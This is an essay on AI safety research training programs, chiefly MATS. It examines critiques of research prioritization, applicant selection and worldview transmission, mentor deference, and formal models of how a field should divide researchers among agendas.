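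Evaluations can also be useful without directly making any model safer. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organize a theory conference that Wentworth admired, thought frightening demonstrations probably influence policy much more than long essays on conceptual alignment. In the comments on his own essay, Wentworth conceded that such work may have value as "propaganda" for AI safety. Having a third of fellows work on evaluations would therefore be more worrying if they all believed they were solving alignment than if they were trying to inform governments.

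### Is it wrong to choose a tractable problem?

A commenter reviewing Wentworth's essay argues that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritization, because researchers should consider both a problem's importance and their chance of making progress on it. For an unsupervised newcomer working on the hardest problems, that chance may be close to zero.

Another reply warned of the opposite mistake, persisting for years with a problem that is hopeless or irrelevant. Theorists don't agree on what the hard parts of alignment are. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, wrote a 27-point list of disagreements with Yudkowsky's account of them. If most lists of the hard parts are wrong, many people who work on the "core" problem will be working on the wrong one. The commenter guessed that this mistake had done as much damage as streetlighting, and pointed to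 the leading agendas of 2018 that had made little progress. This weakens the assumption that Alice's problem was the important one, but doesn't show that Bob's was important.

The researcher Leo Gao replied that most work in any field is bad, often predictably so, but a few people still do good work. Gao estimated that at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, contribute nothing to progress toward general AI, yet AI has advanced alarmingly fast. Gao also compared Wentworth with researchers who once said that neural networks only matched surface patterns and so weren't progress toward real intelligence. Their description was partly accurate, but the networks kept improving, and more direct approaches to building intelligence did no better.

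Wentworth answered that his complaint was about bad alignment work being the most successful at attracting people, not about its volume. He suggested judging a project by whether it would still be relevant after researchers had solved the rest of the problem, since the rest would change unpredictably. Gao replied that several of the most important AI papers had attracted little attention when they came out, so fashion in a field doesn't reliably stop good work.

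Wentworth made an exception for interpretability. He thought 90% of it was bad, usually because of streetlighting, but that its culture was much closer to what he wanted, and that it might plausibly solve the core problems if it had about ten times as long as the field seemed to have. Interpretability was the largest topic at MATS in the winter before the essay appeared, with 44% of fellows. By Wentworth's standard, many of those fellows had chosen a reasonable area, even if the projects that fit into three months were often poor.

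Wentworth's account of where researchers come from was less accurate. He blamed the field's troubles mainly on student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He said these clubs had mostly recruited ordinary science and engineering undergraduates who lacked the skill to see how to approach the hard problems. According to a reply from MATS's perspective, only about 20% of fellows over roughly the last four programs were undergraduates. About half of those accepted were working professionals, and AI safety student groups ranked sixth among the main sources of applicants, behind sources such as personal recommendations and posts on X. In summer 2023, 23% of fellows had a doctorate or were studying for one.

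These figures show that Wentworth's claim about MATS was wrong, but they don't show that its fellows know the wide range of applied mathematics he wanted. He said that a doctorate in machine learning doesn't provide it. The selection argument still holds, because a physicist who needs a new grant every six months also has to show results.

Gietelink Oldenziel agreed with Wentworth that mathematical research was neglected and might prove crucial, but objected that dismissing mainstream work wholesale was unfair to a lot of solid research and risked antagonizing the people whom advocates of theory need to persuade. Some of Wentworth's defenders replied that they had explained the same fundamental difficulties to tens or hundreds of newcomers, who then carried on as before. Another commenter blamed the explanations, saying that critics often repeated one general objection without discussing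 the details of a paper, whereas researchers were often willing to change direction when someone talked through how their particular project might fail. If that is right, having a skeptic go through each fellow's plan could reduce streetlighting without making the program longer.

### Teaching better judgment

Roman Leventov proposed a different remedy in a 2023 open letter to MATS. He argued that independent alignment researchers need to be unusually good at philosophy of science, the study of how scientists form and test theories. The field has no settled methods, many of its questions involve ethics, and independent researchers usually can't run the frequent experiments that help researchers at AI companies correct their mistakes. University students pick up good habits from their advisors over several years, but fellows see their mentors for only a few months. He therefore thought programs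 should teach these skills directly, through more seminars on scientific method and research strategy. In the previous cohort's seminars, he had found only a debate about how much to invest in interpretability and a session on technical writing.

Leventov thought the field should develop only five to seven conceptual approaches to alignment, perhaps fewer, and wanted researchers to be better at choosing and criticizing them. One critic replied that programming already teaches people to think concretely and lets them run experiments so quickly that it is harder to stay wrong.

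MATS replied that it had already run workshops on research strategy, offered individual coaching, and planned workshops on originality for summer 2023. The results that summer suggest that fellows tend to put their mentor's project ahead of extra teaching. MATS offered a broad alignment course with four discussion sessions, but about a quarter of fellows attended none and about 15% attended all four. Many mentors had set their own reading, and some told fellows to give the course low priority. MATS also decided that 23 seminars had been too many given the attendance, and planned 12 to 16 for the winter. Fellows rated their improvement at 7.2 out of 10 for technical skills and 5.9 for developing a theory of change, an account of how their research would reduce risk. The course was broader than what Leventov wanted, but fellows would have had the same trouble finding time for his seminars.

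### Do longer extensions change the problem?

The extension gives some fellows much more time, which might let them take on harder problems, but MATS's review of the April to July 2024 extension suggests that fellows mostly used it to finish what they had started. Almost all continued because they were excited about their existing research. After ten weeks, they were making progress but were still far from publishable results. About 75% went on to publish a paper, a forum post or code.

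The extension also came with deadlines, including one for NeurIPS about seven weeks in, and MATS later considered matching project milestones to conference dates. One fellow, Sara Price, did value the extra time to explore independently and work with people from other streams. But MATS didn't report how many fellows changed problems, and the review drew on only 16 to 18 responses from 36 fellows.

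Extra time may also come too late to help someone like Alice, because the decision to extend a fellowship rests on the first three months of work. Fellows no longer need an outside grant to continue, and MATS accepted 36 of the 50 who applied for the 2024 extension. A mentor who understands why a problem takes a long time can still vouch for a fellow with no results.

In the comments on Wentworth's essay, a physics doctoral student worried that joining MATS would lead to streetlight research. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a critic of mainstream alignment research, agreed and expected the social pressure to continue after the program. He thought the student might do better with $30,000 a year to think about alignment from scratch. MATS advertised a similar amount for each fellow's stipend and computing combined in summer 2026. A defender of MATS replied that mentors and skeptical peers are extremely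 valuable to a new researcher. But he or she agreed that fellows shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early, and wanted some of them to have one or two years to explore. Funders would still have to decide whom to support for a second year, and someone making slow progress on a hard problem might have as little to show as someone making none.

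## Do programs select for and pass on one worldview?

Critics also accuse training programs of recruiting people who already share certain beliefs about AI and then strengthening those beliefs. This is harder to check than what fellows work on, because programs publish lists of projects but seldom ask participants what they believe. Most of the evidence comes from MATS.

### The alleged worldview

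In *Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that protecting the long-term future is a leading moral priority) have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, meaning that the researchers observed the community's practices. According to Princeton CITP, a technology-policy center where several of them worked, they examined four sites: online community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

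None of the four is a mentored program, although career advice leads people to such programs. Observing how a community works also can't show how many of its members hold a given belief.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum goes into more detail about the beliefs themselves. Together with Ahmed and colleagues' description, it suggests a worldview of roughly six claims:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people can do, will very likely arrive within about a decade.
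2. AI far beyond human ability could follow soon afterwards.
3. Such a system could have almost any goal, and would probably seek power because power helps with most goals.
4. An AI takeover, possibly ending in human extinction, is therefore the danger that matters most.
5. Tests of what models can do are good evidence of how close that danger is.
6. Preventing such a catastrophe is one of the best uses of a career.

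The author accepted the reasoning behind the third claim as logical in theory, but complained that people too readily assume it holds in practice and treat anyone who disagrees as uninformed, biased or in denial. The author blamed a feedback loop. People who feel the danger vividly are the ones who join the field. They become senior, set research agendas and influence grants, and newcomers then adopt their views. A training program could contribute to this loop by choosing who joins and by placing them under people who joined earlier.

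The author was writing from general impressions, and commenters challenged them. One said that people at a large AI safety conference were far more cautious, that they considered these outcomes likely enough to work on but not almost certain, and that they also worried about war, pandemics, inequality and climate change. The author agreed and limited the claim to AI safety people within effective altruism. Another commenter distinguished people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone from people who expect AI to be very disruptive whether or not it kills everyone. The author replied that these were variants of one worldview, since both treat AGI as an unprecedented event, and that many people moved between the variants but few left the worldview.

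That reply makes the claim easier to defend but less worrying. If expecting AGI to be a very big deal counts as one worldview, then someone preparing for an AI takeover shares it with someone preparing for a dictator with AI, even though they would fund very different research.

How much people in AI safety agree about catastrophic risk also depends on how people define the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that many definitions restrict it mainly to catastrophic harms from future systems, while a broader one would cover any harm from AI. On the narrow definition, we should expect nearly everyone in the field to worry about catastrophe, just as nearly everyone in cancer research worries about cancer. Agreement on the first, second and fifth claims is better evidence of a shared worldview because people could reject them and still work on catastrophic risk.

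*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) suggests that beliefs about risk vary less between research traditions than critics might expect. It asked 93 safety and ethics researchers to rate four possible harms, including skill erosion, biased decisions and human extinction. Technical researchers, governance researchers and sociotechnical researchers (who study AI together with the people and institutions around it) gave similar ratings for severity. The only clear difference was that governance researchers thought the harms were more imminent. But the survey was small, about 71% of respondents worked in academia, and most were recruited through a conference that brings safety and ethics together, so MATS fellows could give quite different answers.

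### Who hears about MATS

MATS deliberately recruited from a community that already cared about AI risk. In 2023, MATS said it had designed its outreach and selection to attract people motivated to reduce catastrophic risk. It advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety Slack groups, on the job boards of 80,000 Hours and an introductory safety course, and on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It asked people who filled in its summer 2023 interest form how they had heard of the program, and received 381 responses. It concluded that its fellows generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities.

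Critics had warned that safety programs might train people who would then help build more powerful AI, so MATS kept its stipends well below what its typical fellow could earn from an industry internship and required knowledge equivalent to an introductory safety course. These barriers discouraged people who just wanted a step into a machine-learning career, but also capable people who hadn't yet decided what they thought about AI risk.

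For summer 2023, MATS tried to reach more people through Twitter and the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. It expected the average quality of applicants to fall somewhat, but at the time of writing it had not seen a large influx of applicants from either source.

How someone heard about a program is only weak evidence of what they believe. A machine-learning student could find MATS on a job board and disagree with most of the six claims. The interest-form responses are also from 2023, when 461 people applied. About 2,200 applied for summer 2026, and posts on X are among the main sources in recent MATS figures, so the applicant pool has probably become more varied.

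### What MATS selects for

The most direct evidence on selection for beliefs is MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, which has no named author. MATS asked applicants for summer 2026 to rank a set of AI risks, then scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. Applicants with higher scores did considerably better:

| Fifth of applicants by score | Average score | Invited to a work test | Ranked by a stream |
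|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| Second | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% |
| Middle | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% |
| Highest | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% |

The highest-scoring fifth of applicants were about four times as likely as the lowest-scoring fifth to be listed by a stream for an offer or waiting-list place. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that anyone got in because they agreed with MATS. People who have read a lot about AI safety probably know roughly what the reference ordering is, and they may also be better at the research. The score can't separate knowledge from agreement, because someone who thought the ordering was wrong could still reproduce it, and a well-informed skeptic who answered honestly could score 40.

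The relationship is also modest. A randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among the 791 empirical applicants who reached the final stage, the figure was 61%. About three-quarters of the score's advantage over chance therefore remained at that stage, and the margins of error overlap. This doesn't really support MATS's conclusion that most of the effect came from earlier stages and that the score mattered little by the time streams chose. Mentors also seem to favor people with high scores, or with the skills that tend to accompany them.

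The table's averages allow a rough estimate of how much this could narrow a cohort. If everyone in a fifth is assigned that fifth's average score, the mean rises from about 69 among all applicants to about 77 among those ranked, while the standard deviation falls only from about 19 to 17. A stream's list would still contain a wide range of scores. But it would have a larger share of people with very high scores, who must nearly agree with each other, whereas people with low scores can disagree in many different ways. The chance that two randomly chosen people are both from the highest fifth rises from about 4% among all applicants to 12% among those ranked.

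The number of types of AI safety involvement an applicant listed, such as courses and research programs, predicted their MATS ranking only slightly better than chance, at 52.5%. If MATS mainly rewarded community membership, applicants with more types of involvement should have done much better. MATS noted that this measure is crude, because someone with one substantial program looks the same as someone with three superficial ones.

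By contrast, applicants with a reference from an AI safety organization had a 12.4% higher chance of being ranked (probably meaning percentage points), according to the same selection analysis in MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*. Applicants with references from government, policy organizations and other industries tended to have lower chances. People who had applied before also did better, with 15.2% ranked compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants, mostly because a larger share of them got through the early stages.

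All this would discourage an outsider, but it isn't clear evidence of selection for beliefs. A reference from a safety organization usually means the applicant has done relevant work there, and MATS's scoring formula explicitly rewards relevant experience. Someone with a government reference may have applied to the policy tracks, where a smaller share of applicants received offers. Comparing applicants with similar scores within each track would be much more informative.

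MATS has considered selecting more strongly for commitment. Chris Ackerman argued for this in an internal memo, and the selection analysis recommended keeping the risk-ranking question as an effective screen that takes little effort. Agreement with the reference ordering currently only correlates with success. If MATS used the score as a cutoff, it would reject people for disagreeing, and applicants would soon learn the expected answer. MATS would learn more about applicants' understanding by asking them to defend their ranking and grading the argument, though marking would take longer.

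### Learning from mentors without deferring to them

Fellows may also change their minds after they arrive, which selection can't explain. The main worry here is deference, which means holding a view because a trusted person holds it, without checking the reasons. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes newcomers who are confused by the arguments for AI risk but still accept the conclusions. It also gives a reason not to worry too much, since people may be able to do useful work without their own view of why AI safety matters. An engineer can build a reliable testing tool based on someone else's theory, but if the theory is wrong, everyone who deferred to it will share the error.

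MATS responded to this worry in 2023 by saying that it told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentor thinks about the problem without simply adopting the mentor's conclusions. It also pointed to the research plans in which fellows had to explain why their projects mattered. Fellows usually shared an office with their own stream, but MATS tried to mix the streams in housing and discussion groups. Seminars included opposing views on alignment, and several fellows had changed mentors when their interests diverged.

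MATS's surveys offer some support for this approach. At the start and end of the program, fellows rated their understanding of the major alignment organizations' agendas out of 10. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, reports an average gain of 1.75 points. For the following winter's program, Rocket and colleagues report a gain of 1.93 points, compared with 1.53 for technical skill, 1.35 for judgment about research direction and 1.25 for theory of change. By their own ratings, fellows improved more in breadth than in the other three areas, which counts against the view that MATS teaches people only their mentor's specialty.

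The ratings are subjective, however, and in summer 2023 two fellows rated themselves one point lower at the end. MATS suggested that they might have been inconsistent or realized how little they had known. Mentors rated fellows' breadth lower than their technical skill in both cohorts.

The question also limits what a high score can mean. To get 10, a fellow had to be able to talk to a researcher from any major alignment organization and pass as fluent in that organization's agenda. This is a demanding test of understanding other people's views, but a fellow could pass it without ever questioning the assumptions those organizations share, or being able to explain why an AI ethics researcher or an AGI skeptic disagrees with all of them.

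MATS's attempts to mix fellows from different streams also reached only some of them. In summer 2023, about a quarter of fellows never attended the mixed discussion groups. The next winter, MATS replaced the groups with seven weekly discussions of strategy. The median fellow attended four, and more than half of fellows wanted fewer discussions. MATS then made the discussions opt-in, which made it easier for the fellows least interested in other views to skip them.

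The discussions covered basic disagreements, such as how hard alignment is and whether the world is vulnerable to AI, but the first week's question, "How Will AGI Arise?", presupposed that AGI would arise. Eleven people gave the twelve seminars that winter, and all of them worked on AI safety or governance. At least five had mentored at MATS that winter or the previous summer. The speakers also disagreed about many things, and one, David Krueger, has criticized parts of the community for avoiding academic venues, but none was there to argue that the field was worrying about the wrong thing.

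In summer 2023, about a quarter of fellows said they had total control over their research direction, about a quarter chose a project from a list or were assigned one, and the rest were somewhere in between. One fellow wrote that without their mentor's judgment they would have worked on "far less promising stuff". That may be true, but the fellow had presumably learned what counts as promising partly from the same mentor.

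Fellows who credited less of MATS's value to their mentor were more likely to report getting better at developing a theory of change. Having a less dominant mentor may have given them more reason to think for themselves, or people who already thought for themselves may have relied less on their mentors. MATS attributed the pattern to its coaching and other activities outside mentorship, which is also plausible.

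University supervisors can be just as restrictive. Bo and colleagues interviewed 17 researchers, some of whom described advisors who opposed research with human participants. One doctoral student planned to include the topics they thought important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. The interviewees had volunteered for a study of this subject, so they probably had more such experiences than most researchers. Still, if junior researchers at universities also have to hide their interests, moving the training there wouldn't remove the pressure to defer.

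### Interest in jobs at AI companies

The dispute over the winter 2023-24 careers fair was partly about worldview. The organizations fellows most wanted to see there were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Akash, the commenter who worked in AI policy, thought most fellows could do more good at government institutes, independent evaluators or new organizations, and asked whether something in MATS's culture made the three companies so attractive.

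Kidd's simpler explanation was that most fellows were working on interpretability, oversight or control, areas where the companies had leading teams. He also said more people in the field had come to believe that most useful alignment research would happen inside the companies or at outside evaluators with special access to the companies' models. Nanda, who acknowledged his bias as a DeepMind employee, agreed that the preferences were reasonable. He thought it extremely important for whoever builds AGI to have an excellent alignment team, and considered company teams a better place for early-career researchers to learn.

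Akash replied that this answered a different question, because sending people to company safety teams could do some good and still be a poor use of the program if governance was more neglected. Akash also said that the companies were already popular and could pay far more than governments.

Kidd also defended the fellows' motives. Mentors had rated how strongly each fellow was motivated to achieve good outcomes from AI. The median rating was 8 out of 10, and 85% of fellows scored at least 6. A score of 5 meant the fellow cared but might switch to something else if AI safety became too inconvenient. Only 3.7% of surveyed alumni said they were working on making AI more capable, though alumni who had left AI safety may have been less likely to answer.

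Another commenter objected that many of the mentors giving these ratings worked at the companies or closely with them. Kidd then split the ratings by type of mentor. Company mentors gave an average rating of 7.3 and rated 78% of their fellows at 6 or above, compared with 8.0 and 90% for other mentors. Of the fellows who scored 5 or below, 63% had a company mentor, compared with 27% of those who scored higher.

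Company mentors weren't inflating scores relative to other mentors. Kidd thought they were probably stricter and had more fellows with weaker motivation. The commenter thought weaker motivation was the much more likely explanation. The data can't show which explanation is right, because each mentor rated only their own fellows. Having two mentors from different employers rate the same fellow would help.

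Even accurate ratings would mostly not resolve the original concern, because a highly motivated person can still be wrong about where to work. The commenter mainly argued that people employed by an AI company have a strong reason not to conclude that working there is harmful. That applies to mentors as well as fellows. Nonprofits have a similar problem, since many depend on donors who take AI takeover seriously.

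MATS's later data doesn't show clearly how many fellows joined frontier labs. In its 2025 alumni survey, MATS counted 50% to 100% of each cohort's respondents under frontier labs and 83% to 100% under AI safety organizations, so many people must be in both categories. Most respondents were also alumni who were still engaged with MATS.

### Do fellows learn too little about the risks?

Some people make almost the opposite criticism. A researcher who was a MATS fellow in the summers of 2023 and 2025 wrote that people deeply concerned about extinction from AI were the exception in both cohorts. The post quoted an estimate from Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, that at the end of the program half of the participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human existence.

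The alumnus thought this was only somewhat true. A few fellows in 2025 seemed never to have considered the question, but most were very worried. In an informal poll, a significant minority said they had ordered a forthcoming book by Yudkowsky, which is a reasonable sign of interest in extinction risk but not of agreement. The alumnus also remembered having to take an introductory safety course before the 2023 program, but not before the 2025 one.

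As a remedy, the alumnus suggested testing applicants, without access to the internet or a language model, on questions such as why training might give a system power-seeking drives and why something smarter than people would or wouldn't be dangerous. The alumnus also wanted MATS to say openly that AI could kill everyone, which might put off people who mainly wanted MATS on their CV.

One commenter replied that someone can do excellent work without believing in extinction risk, for example by building research tools, and that skilled people were now scarcer than good ideas. A critic answered that someone who doesn't care about the risks will usually take a better-paid job making AI more powerful. MATS has little control over fellows once they leave, so selecting for the right motives and encouraging them may be its best way to influence what fellows do later. Others said that pride in good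 work and curiosity could be enough motivation.

If Habryka is even roughly right, most fellows don't leave MATS as committed believers in AI takeover. But they could still have absorbed a worldview without learning the arguments for it. A fellow might assume that AGI is close and that experiments on current models are the way to make it safe, because everyone in the office works on that basis. That fellow would clearly be deferring to others, and would be badly placed to notice if the assumptions were wrong.

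Another commenter, recalling the winter 2023-24 cohort, thought the field would have been meaningfully worse off if MATS had continued to send strong engineers into mechanistic interpretability without teaching them to judge whether it was useful. On this view, teaching fellows the basic arguments about risk makes them more independent, because they can then question their mentor's agenda.

The proposed test could select for one worldview, depending on how MATS marked it. Two of the alumnus's four questions allowed applicants to argue against the usual view, which is promising. But the alumnus also had little hope for people who had not already concluded that AI threatens human existence, and suggested selecting those who "already get it". That would select for agreement with the conclusion as well as for understanding. A skeptic who could accurately state the case for AI takeover and explain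 what was wrong with it would be useful in any cohort and should pass.

### Insularity, trust and speed

Programs like MATS are part of a small and closely connected field. Transformer reports that a tight circle of donors linked to effective altruism funds many of these programs, including MATS and ARENA. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the risks of advanced AI. Researchers, funders and company employees often live near each other and are friends, housemates or partners. In winter 2023-24, MATS fellows lived and worked on a Berkeley campus that they shared with the team behind LessWrong.

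Transformer warns that people in such a setting may mistake agreement for truth. It cites researchers who compared work on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with ape-language research from 50 years ago. They thought a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected dangerous AI might read too much into ambiguous behavior. The researchers wanted stricter standards of evidence because they took the risk of scheming seriously.

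Silva calls the community "dynamic, yet insular". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, found that safety and ethics researchers cluster strongly within their own fields, with only fragile links between the two. Silva also repeats an argument by Gebru and Torres that the movement's intellectual roots connect it to eugenics. Even if that history is right, it is weak evidence of what a fellow who arrived in 2026 believes.

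A close community also has advantages. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to assess someone he already knows than a stranger from the internet. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. People who trust each other can share unfinished results, get criticism the same day and start working together without a long hiring process, which matters a great deal to researchers who think they have only a few years.

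Programs can also help outsiders earn that trust. Someone with no friends in Berkeley can apply, work with a mentor for three months and leave with a recommendation that employers take seriously. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 24 of the 123 respondents credited professional connections from the program and 21 credited a mentor's reference. Without such programs, unknown researchers would depend even more on already knowing people in the field. But applicants with a reference from a safety organization have an advantage, which suggests that many successful applicants already had contacts in the field before MATS.

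Speed and trust are most useful when mistakes come to light quickly, so insularity is more dangerous for the field's worldview than for its technical methods. The interpretability researchers who overestimated sparse autoencoders discovered their mistake in under two years because a simple experiment could show that another method did better. No comparable experiment can show whether an AI takeover is more likely than a slow loss of human influence, or whether preparing for one leaves people unprepared for the other. A community could be wrong about these questions for much longer, especially if its members rarely spoke to anyone who disagreed.

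Krueger once asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Talking only to collaborators leaves out the people most likely to object to a project's premises, though it may be an efficient way to finish the project. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers keep their close networks but document and share their work well enough for outsiders to check it. Programs could do this with little effort by publishing fellows' research plans, including why the fellows think their projects would reduce risk.

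### Do beliefs change during a program?

No program appears to have published a survey that asked participants the same questions about AI risk before and after they took part. ARENA's before-and-after question about career confidence comes closest, but participants can become more confident about a career without changing their forecasts about AI. MATS asks fellows how well they understand different agendas and how strong their theory of change is, but not which agenda they favor or when they expect AGI.

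MATS already has baseline data for testing whether its program passes on its view of the risks. Before the summer 2026 program, 2,199 people answered its risk-ranking question, including those who later joined, those on the waiting list and those it rejected. MATS could ask the fellows and the people on the waiting list to rank the same risks again. If only the fellows had moved toward the reference ordering, this would be good evidence that the program had this effect.

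The survey would only detect fairly large effects. If 108 fellows and 63 people from the waiting list all responded, it could reliably detect a difference of about 8 points between the groups' average changes, assuming those changes varied about as much as the original scores. That is about the size of the gap in average score between all applicants and those ranked by a stream. Pooling several cohorts would make smaller effects detectable. MATS could also ask each person, before and after the program, for the best argument against their own ranking. Among fellows who moved toward MATS's ordering, those who could explain the case against it better than before would have learned something, and those who could no longer explain it would probably have deferred.

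## When does concentrating on a few agendas help a field?

Even if training programs steer newcomers into a few agendas, that may not be a mistake. It depends on how a research community should divide its people among agendas, a question philosophers of science have studied with mathematical models since 1990. The models are very simple and were not built for AI safety, but they help show which facts would favor concentration and which would favor spreading out.

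Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) begins with a conflict between what is reasonable for one scientist and what is good for the community. Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule. They can study X-ray images or build models by guesswork. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use them. But only guesswork would have succeeded with this molecule, so they never find its structure, even though each chemist chose sensibly.

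Kitcher's real example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had seemingly rigorous arguments that no available force could move a continent. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for having them, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

### Example: sixty researchers and two agendas

Kitcher gives each method a return function, which is its chance of success if n people work on it. One of his functions rises quickly at first and then levels off. Suppose sixty researchers are choosing between two agendas that behave like this:

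chance that A succeeds = 0.5 × (1 − e^(−n/20))

chance that B succeeds = 0.2 × (1 − e^(−n/20))

However many people join, A's chance can't exceed 50% and B's can't exceed 20%. The first twenty people on an agenda achieve 63% of what is possible, the next twenty add 23%, and the twenty after that add only 9%. The chance that at least one agenda succeeds depends on how the researchers divide and on whether the agendas tend to fail together:

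| People on A and B | If the outcomes are independent | If B can succeed only where A does |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 0 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 45 and 15 | 50.6% | 44.7% |
| 30 and 30 | 48.3% | 38.8% |

Spreading people across agendas helps when adding people to one agenda has diminishing returns and the agendas often fail in different cases. Moving 15 people to B lowers A's chance of success by only 2.8 percentage points, because the last 15 people on A were adding little. The move gives B a 10.6% chance, but B's success only matters if A fails. The move is therefore worthwhile if A would fail in at least 26% of the cases where B succeeds. If the outcomes are independent, that figure is 55%. If B can succeed only where A does, it is zero, and the 15 people's work is wasted.

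Kitcher assumed that the two methods could never both succeed, which makes spreading out look better. On that assumption, the best number of people on A is:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Here N is the number of researchers, k is how quickly the methods respond to extra people (1/20 in the example), and p₁ and p₂ are the highest chances of success each method can reach. The formula gives a split of 39 people on A and 21 on B. If the outcomes are independent, the best split is 44 and 16. Kitcher made the assumption to simplify the algebra and said that similar conclusions hold without it. This is true for independent outcomes but not for agendas that fail together.

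Smaller fields should concentrate more. In the example, if outcomes are independent and there are 28 or fewer researchers, everyone should work on A, because even the last person to join would add more there than on B. The case for concentrating on the most promising agenda therefore weakens as AI safety grows.

All this assumes that researchers know which agenda is better. Suppose they know that one agenda can reach a 50% chance of success and the other 20%, but have no idea which is which. Putting everyone on one agenda gives an average chance of 33.3%, while an even split gives 48.3%. They should prefer a 45–15 split to an even one only if they are at least 80% sure which agenda is better. Few people could justify that much confidence about AI safety agendas, so uncertainty seems to me a better reason for variety than diminishing returns alone.

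### Why a mentor's value depends on the other mentors

Rocket and colleagues remark that a mentor's marginal value depends on which others MATS has already chosen, and the same reasoning explains why. Suppose each mentor in the example brings five fellows. The first mentor on agenda A raises the chance of success by 11.1 percentage points, but an equally good tenth mentor raises it by only 1.2. With 45 people already on A, a first mentor on B would add 2.4 points, twice as much as the tenth on A, although B is much less promising.

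Mentors can also make each other's work more valuable. MATS wants a "diverse portfolio of research bets" partly because some agendas may need complementary approaches to be useful. For example, a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its overseers is more useful if someone else has worked out what to do with the model once it is caught. Advisors who rate mentors one at a time will miss both effects unless someone then looks at the whole list.

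A program should also consider how researchers across the whole field are divided between agendas, not just its own fellows. If 45 people elsewhere already work on agenda A, a program with 15 fellows should put all of them on agenda B, even if that makes its cohort look narrow. If every program instead copied the ideal split for the whole field without checking what the others were doing, the overall split would be fine only if the researchers outside the programs were already well divided.

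### Critical mass, mentoring and tools

Returns don't always diminish from the start. A new agenda may achieve almost nothing until enough people have built its basic tools and can check each other's work. Kitcher's other return function starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off when an agenda has all the people it can use. If m is that number, the function is:

chance of success = p × (3(n/m)² − 2(n/m)³)

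If each agenda in the example needs 60 people to reach its full potential, putting everyone on A gives a 50% chance of success, while putting 45 on A and 15 on B gives only 44%. Fifteen people are too few to make real progress on B, and they would have helped more on A. But if each agenda needs only 30 people, an even split achieves the full potential of both and gives a 60% chance. The need for critical mass therefore favors concentration only while a field is too small to support several agendas properly, and it is never a reason to spread newcomers one by one over dozens of topics.

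Defenders of concentration can also point to mentoring. A newcomer on a popular agenda can have an experienced supervisor, good teaching materials and working software, and may learn far more than someone working alone on a neglected problem. In the original example, suppose poorer mentoring made the 15 people on B half as productive. At 48.2%, the 45 and 15 split would still be slightly better than putting everyone on A. If they were only a third as productive, the split would be slightly worse, at 47.2%. A neglected agenda can therefore be worth staffing even if its mentoring is clearly worse, but not if newcomers have almost no help.

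But a flaw in a shared tool affects everyone who uses it. Many sparse-autoencoder researchers relied on the same measures of progress, so they were slow to notice that these measures were poor indicators of how useful the autoencoders were.

### Will anyone choose the less promising agenda?

Kitcher's chemists went wrong because each wanted only to use the better method. He also imagines chemists in a neighboring country who care only about winning a prize. If a method works, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so a method becomes less attractive as more chemists use it.

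In the 60-person example, each researcher has a 0.8% chance of winning if everyone works on A. The first person to move to B would have a 1.0% chance. People keep moving until 54 are on A and six are on B, when nobody gains by switching. The field's chance of success is then 49.4%, so researchers acting selfishly have achieved more than half of the possible improvement.

The need for a critical mass can keep researchers from switching agendas. Suppose an agenda needs 15 people to reach its full potential. One person who left A for B would have only a 0.3% chance of the prize, so nobody would go alone. But if ten people moved together, each would have a 1.5% chance. Kitcher thought laboratory heads might solve this problem if they could take their students with them. A training program could do the same by giving a mentor on a neglected agenda several fellows at once, or by recruiting a few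 such mentors together.

Michael Strevens developed the idea further in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if others were close behind. Strevens argued that this rule, which can seem unfair, helps divide researchers among projects in a way that benefits society. It works best when a second success adds little, such as working out the structure of a molecule after someone else has already done so.

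*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this defense relies on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated. If many can't be, society needs people to repeat studies, and the priority rule discourages that. AI safety has the same need. Someone who checks a popular method against a simple alternative may save the field years of work, but will often get less credit than someone who invents a new version of the method.

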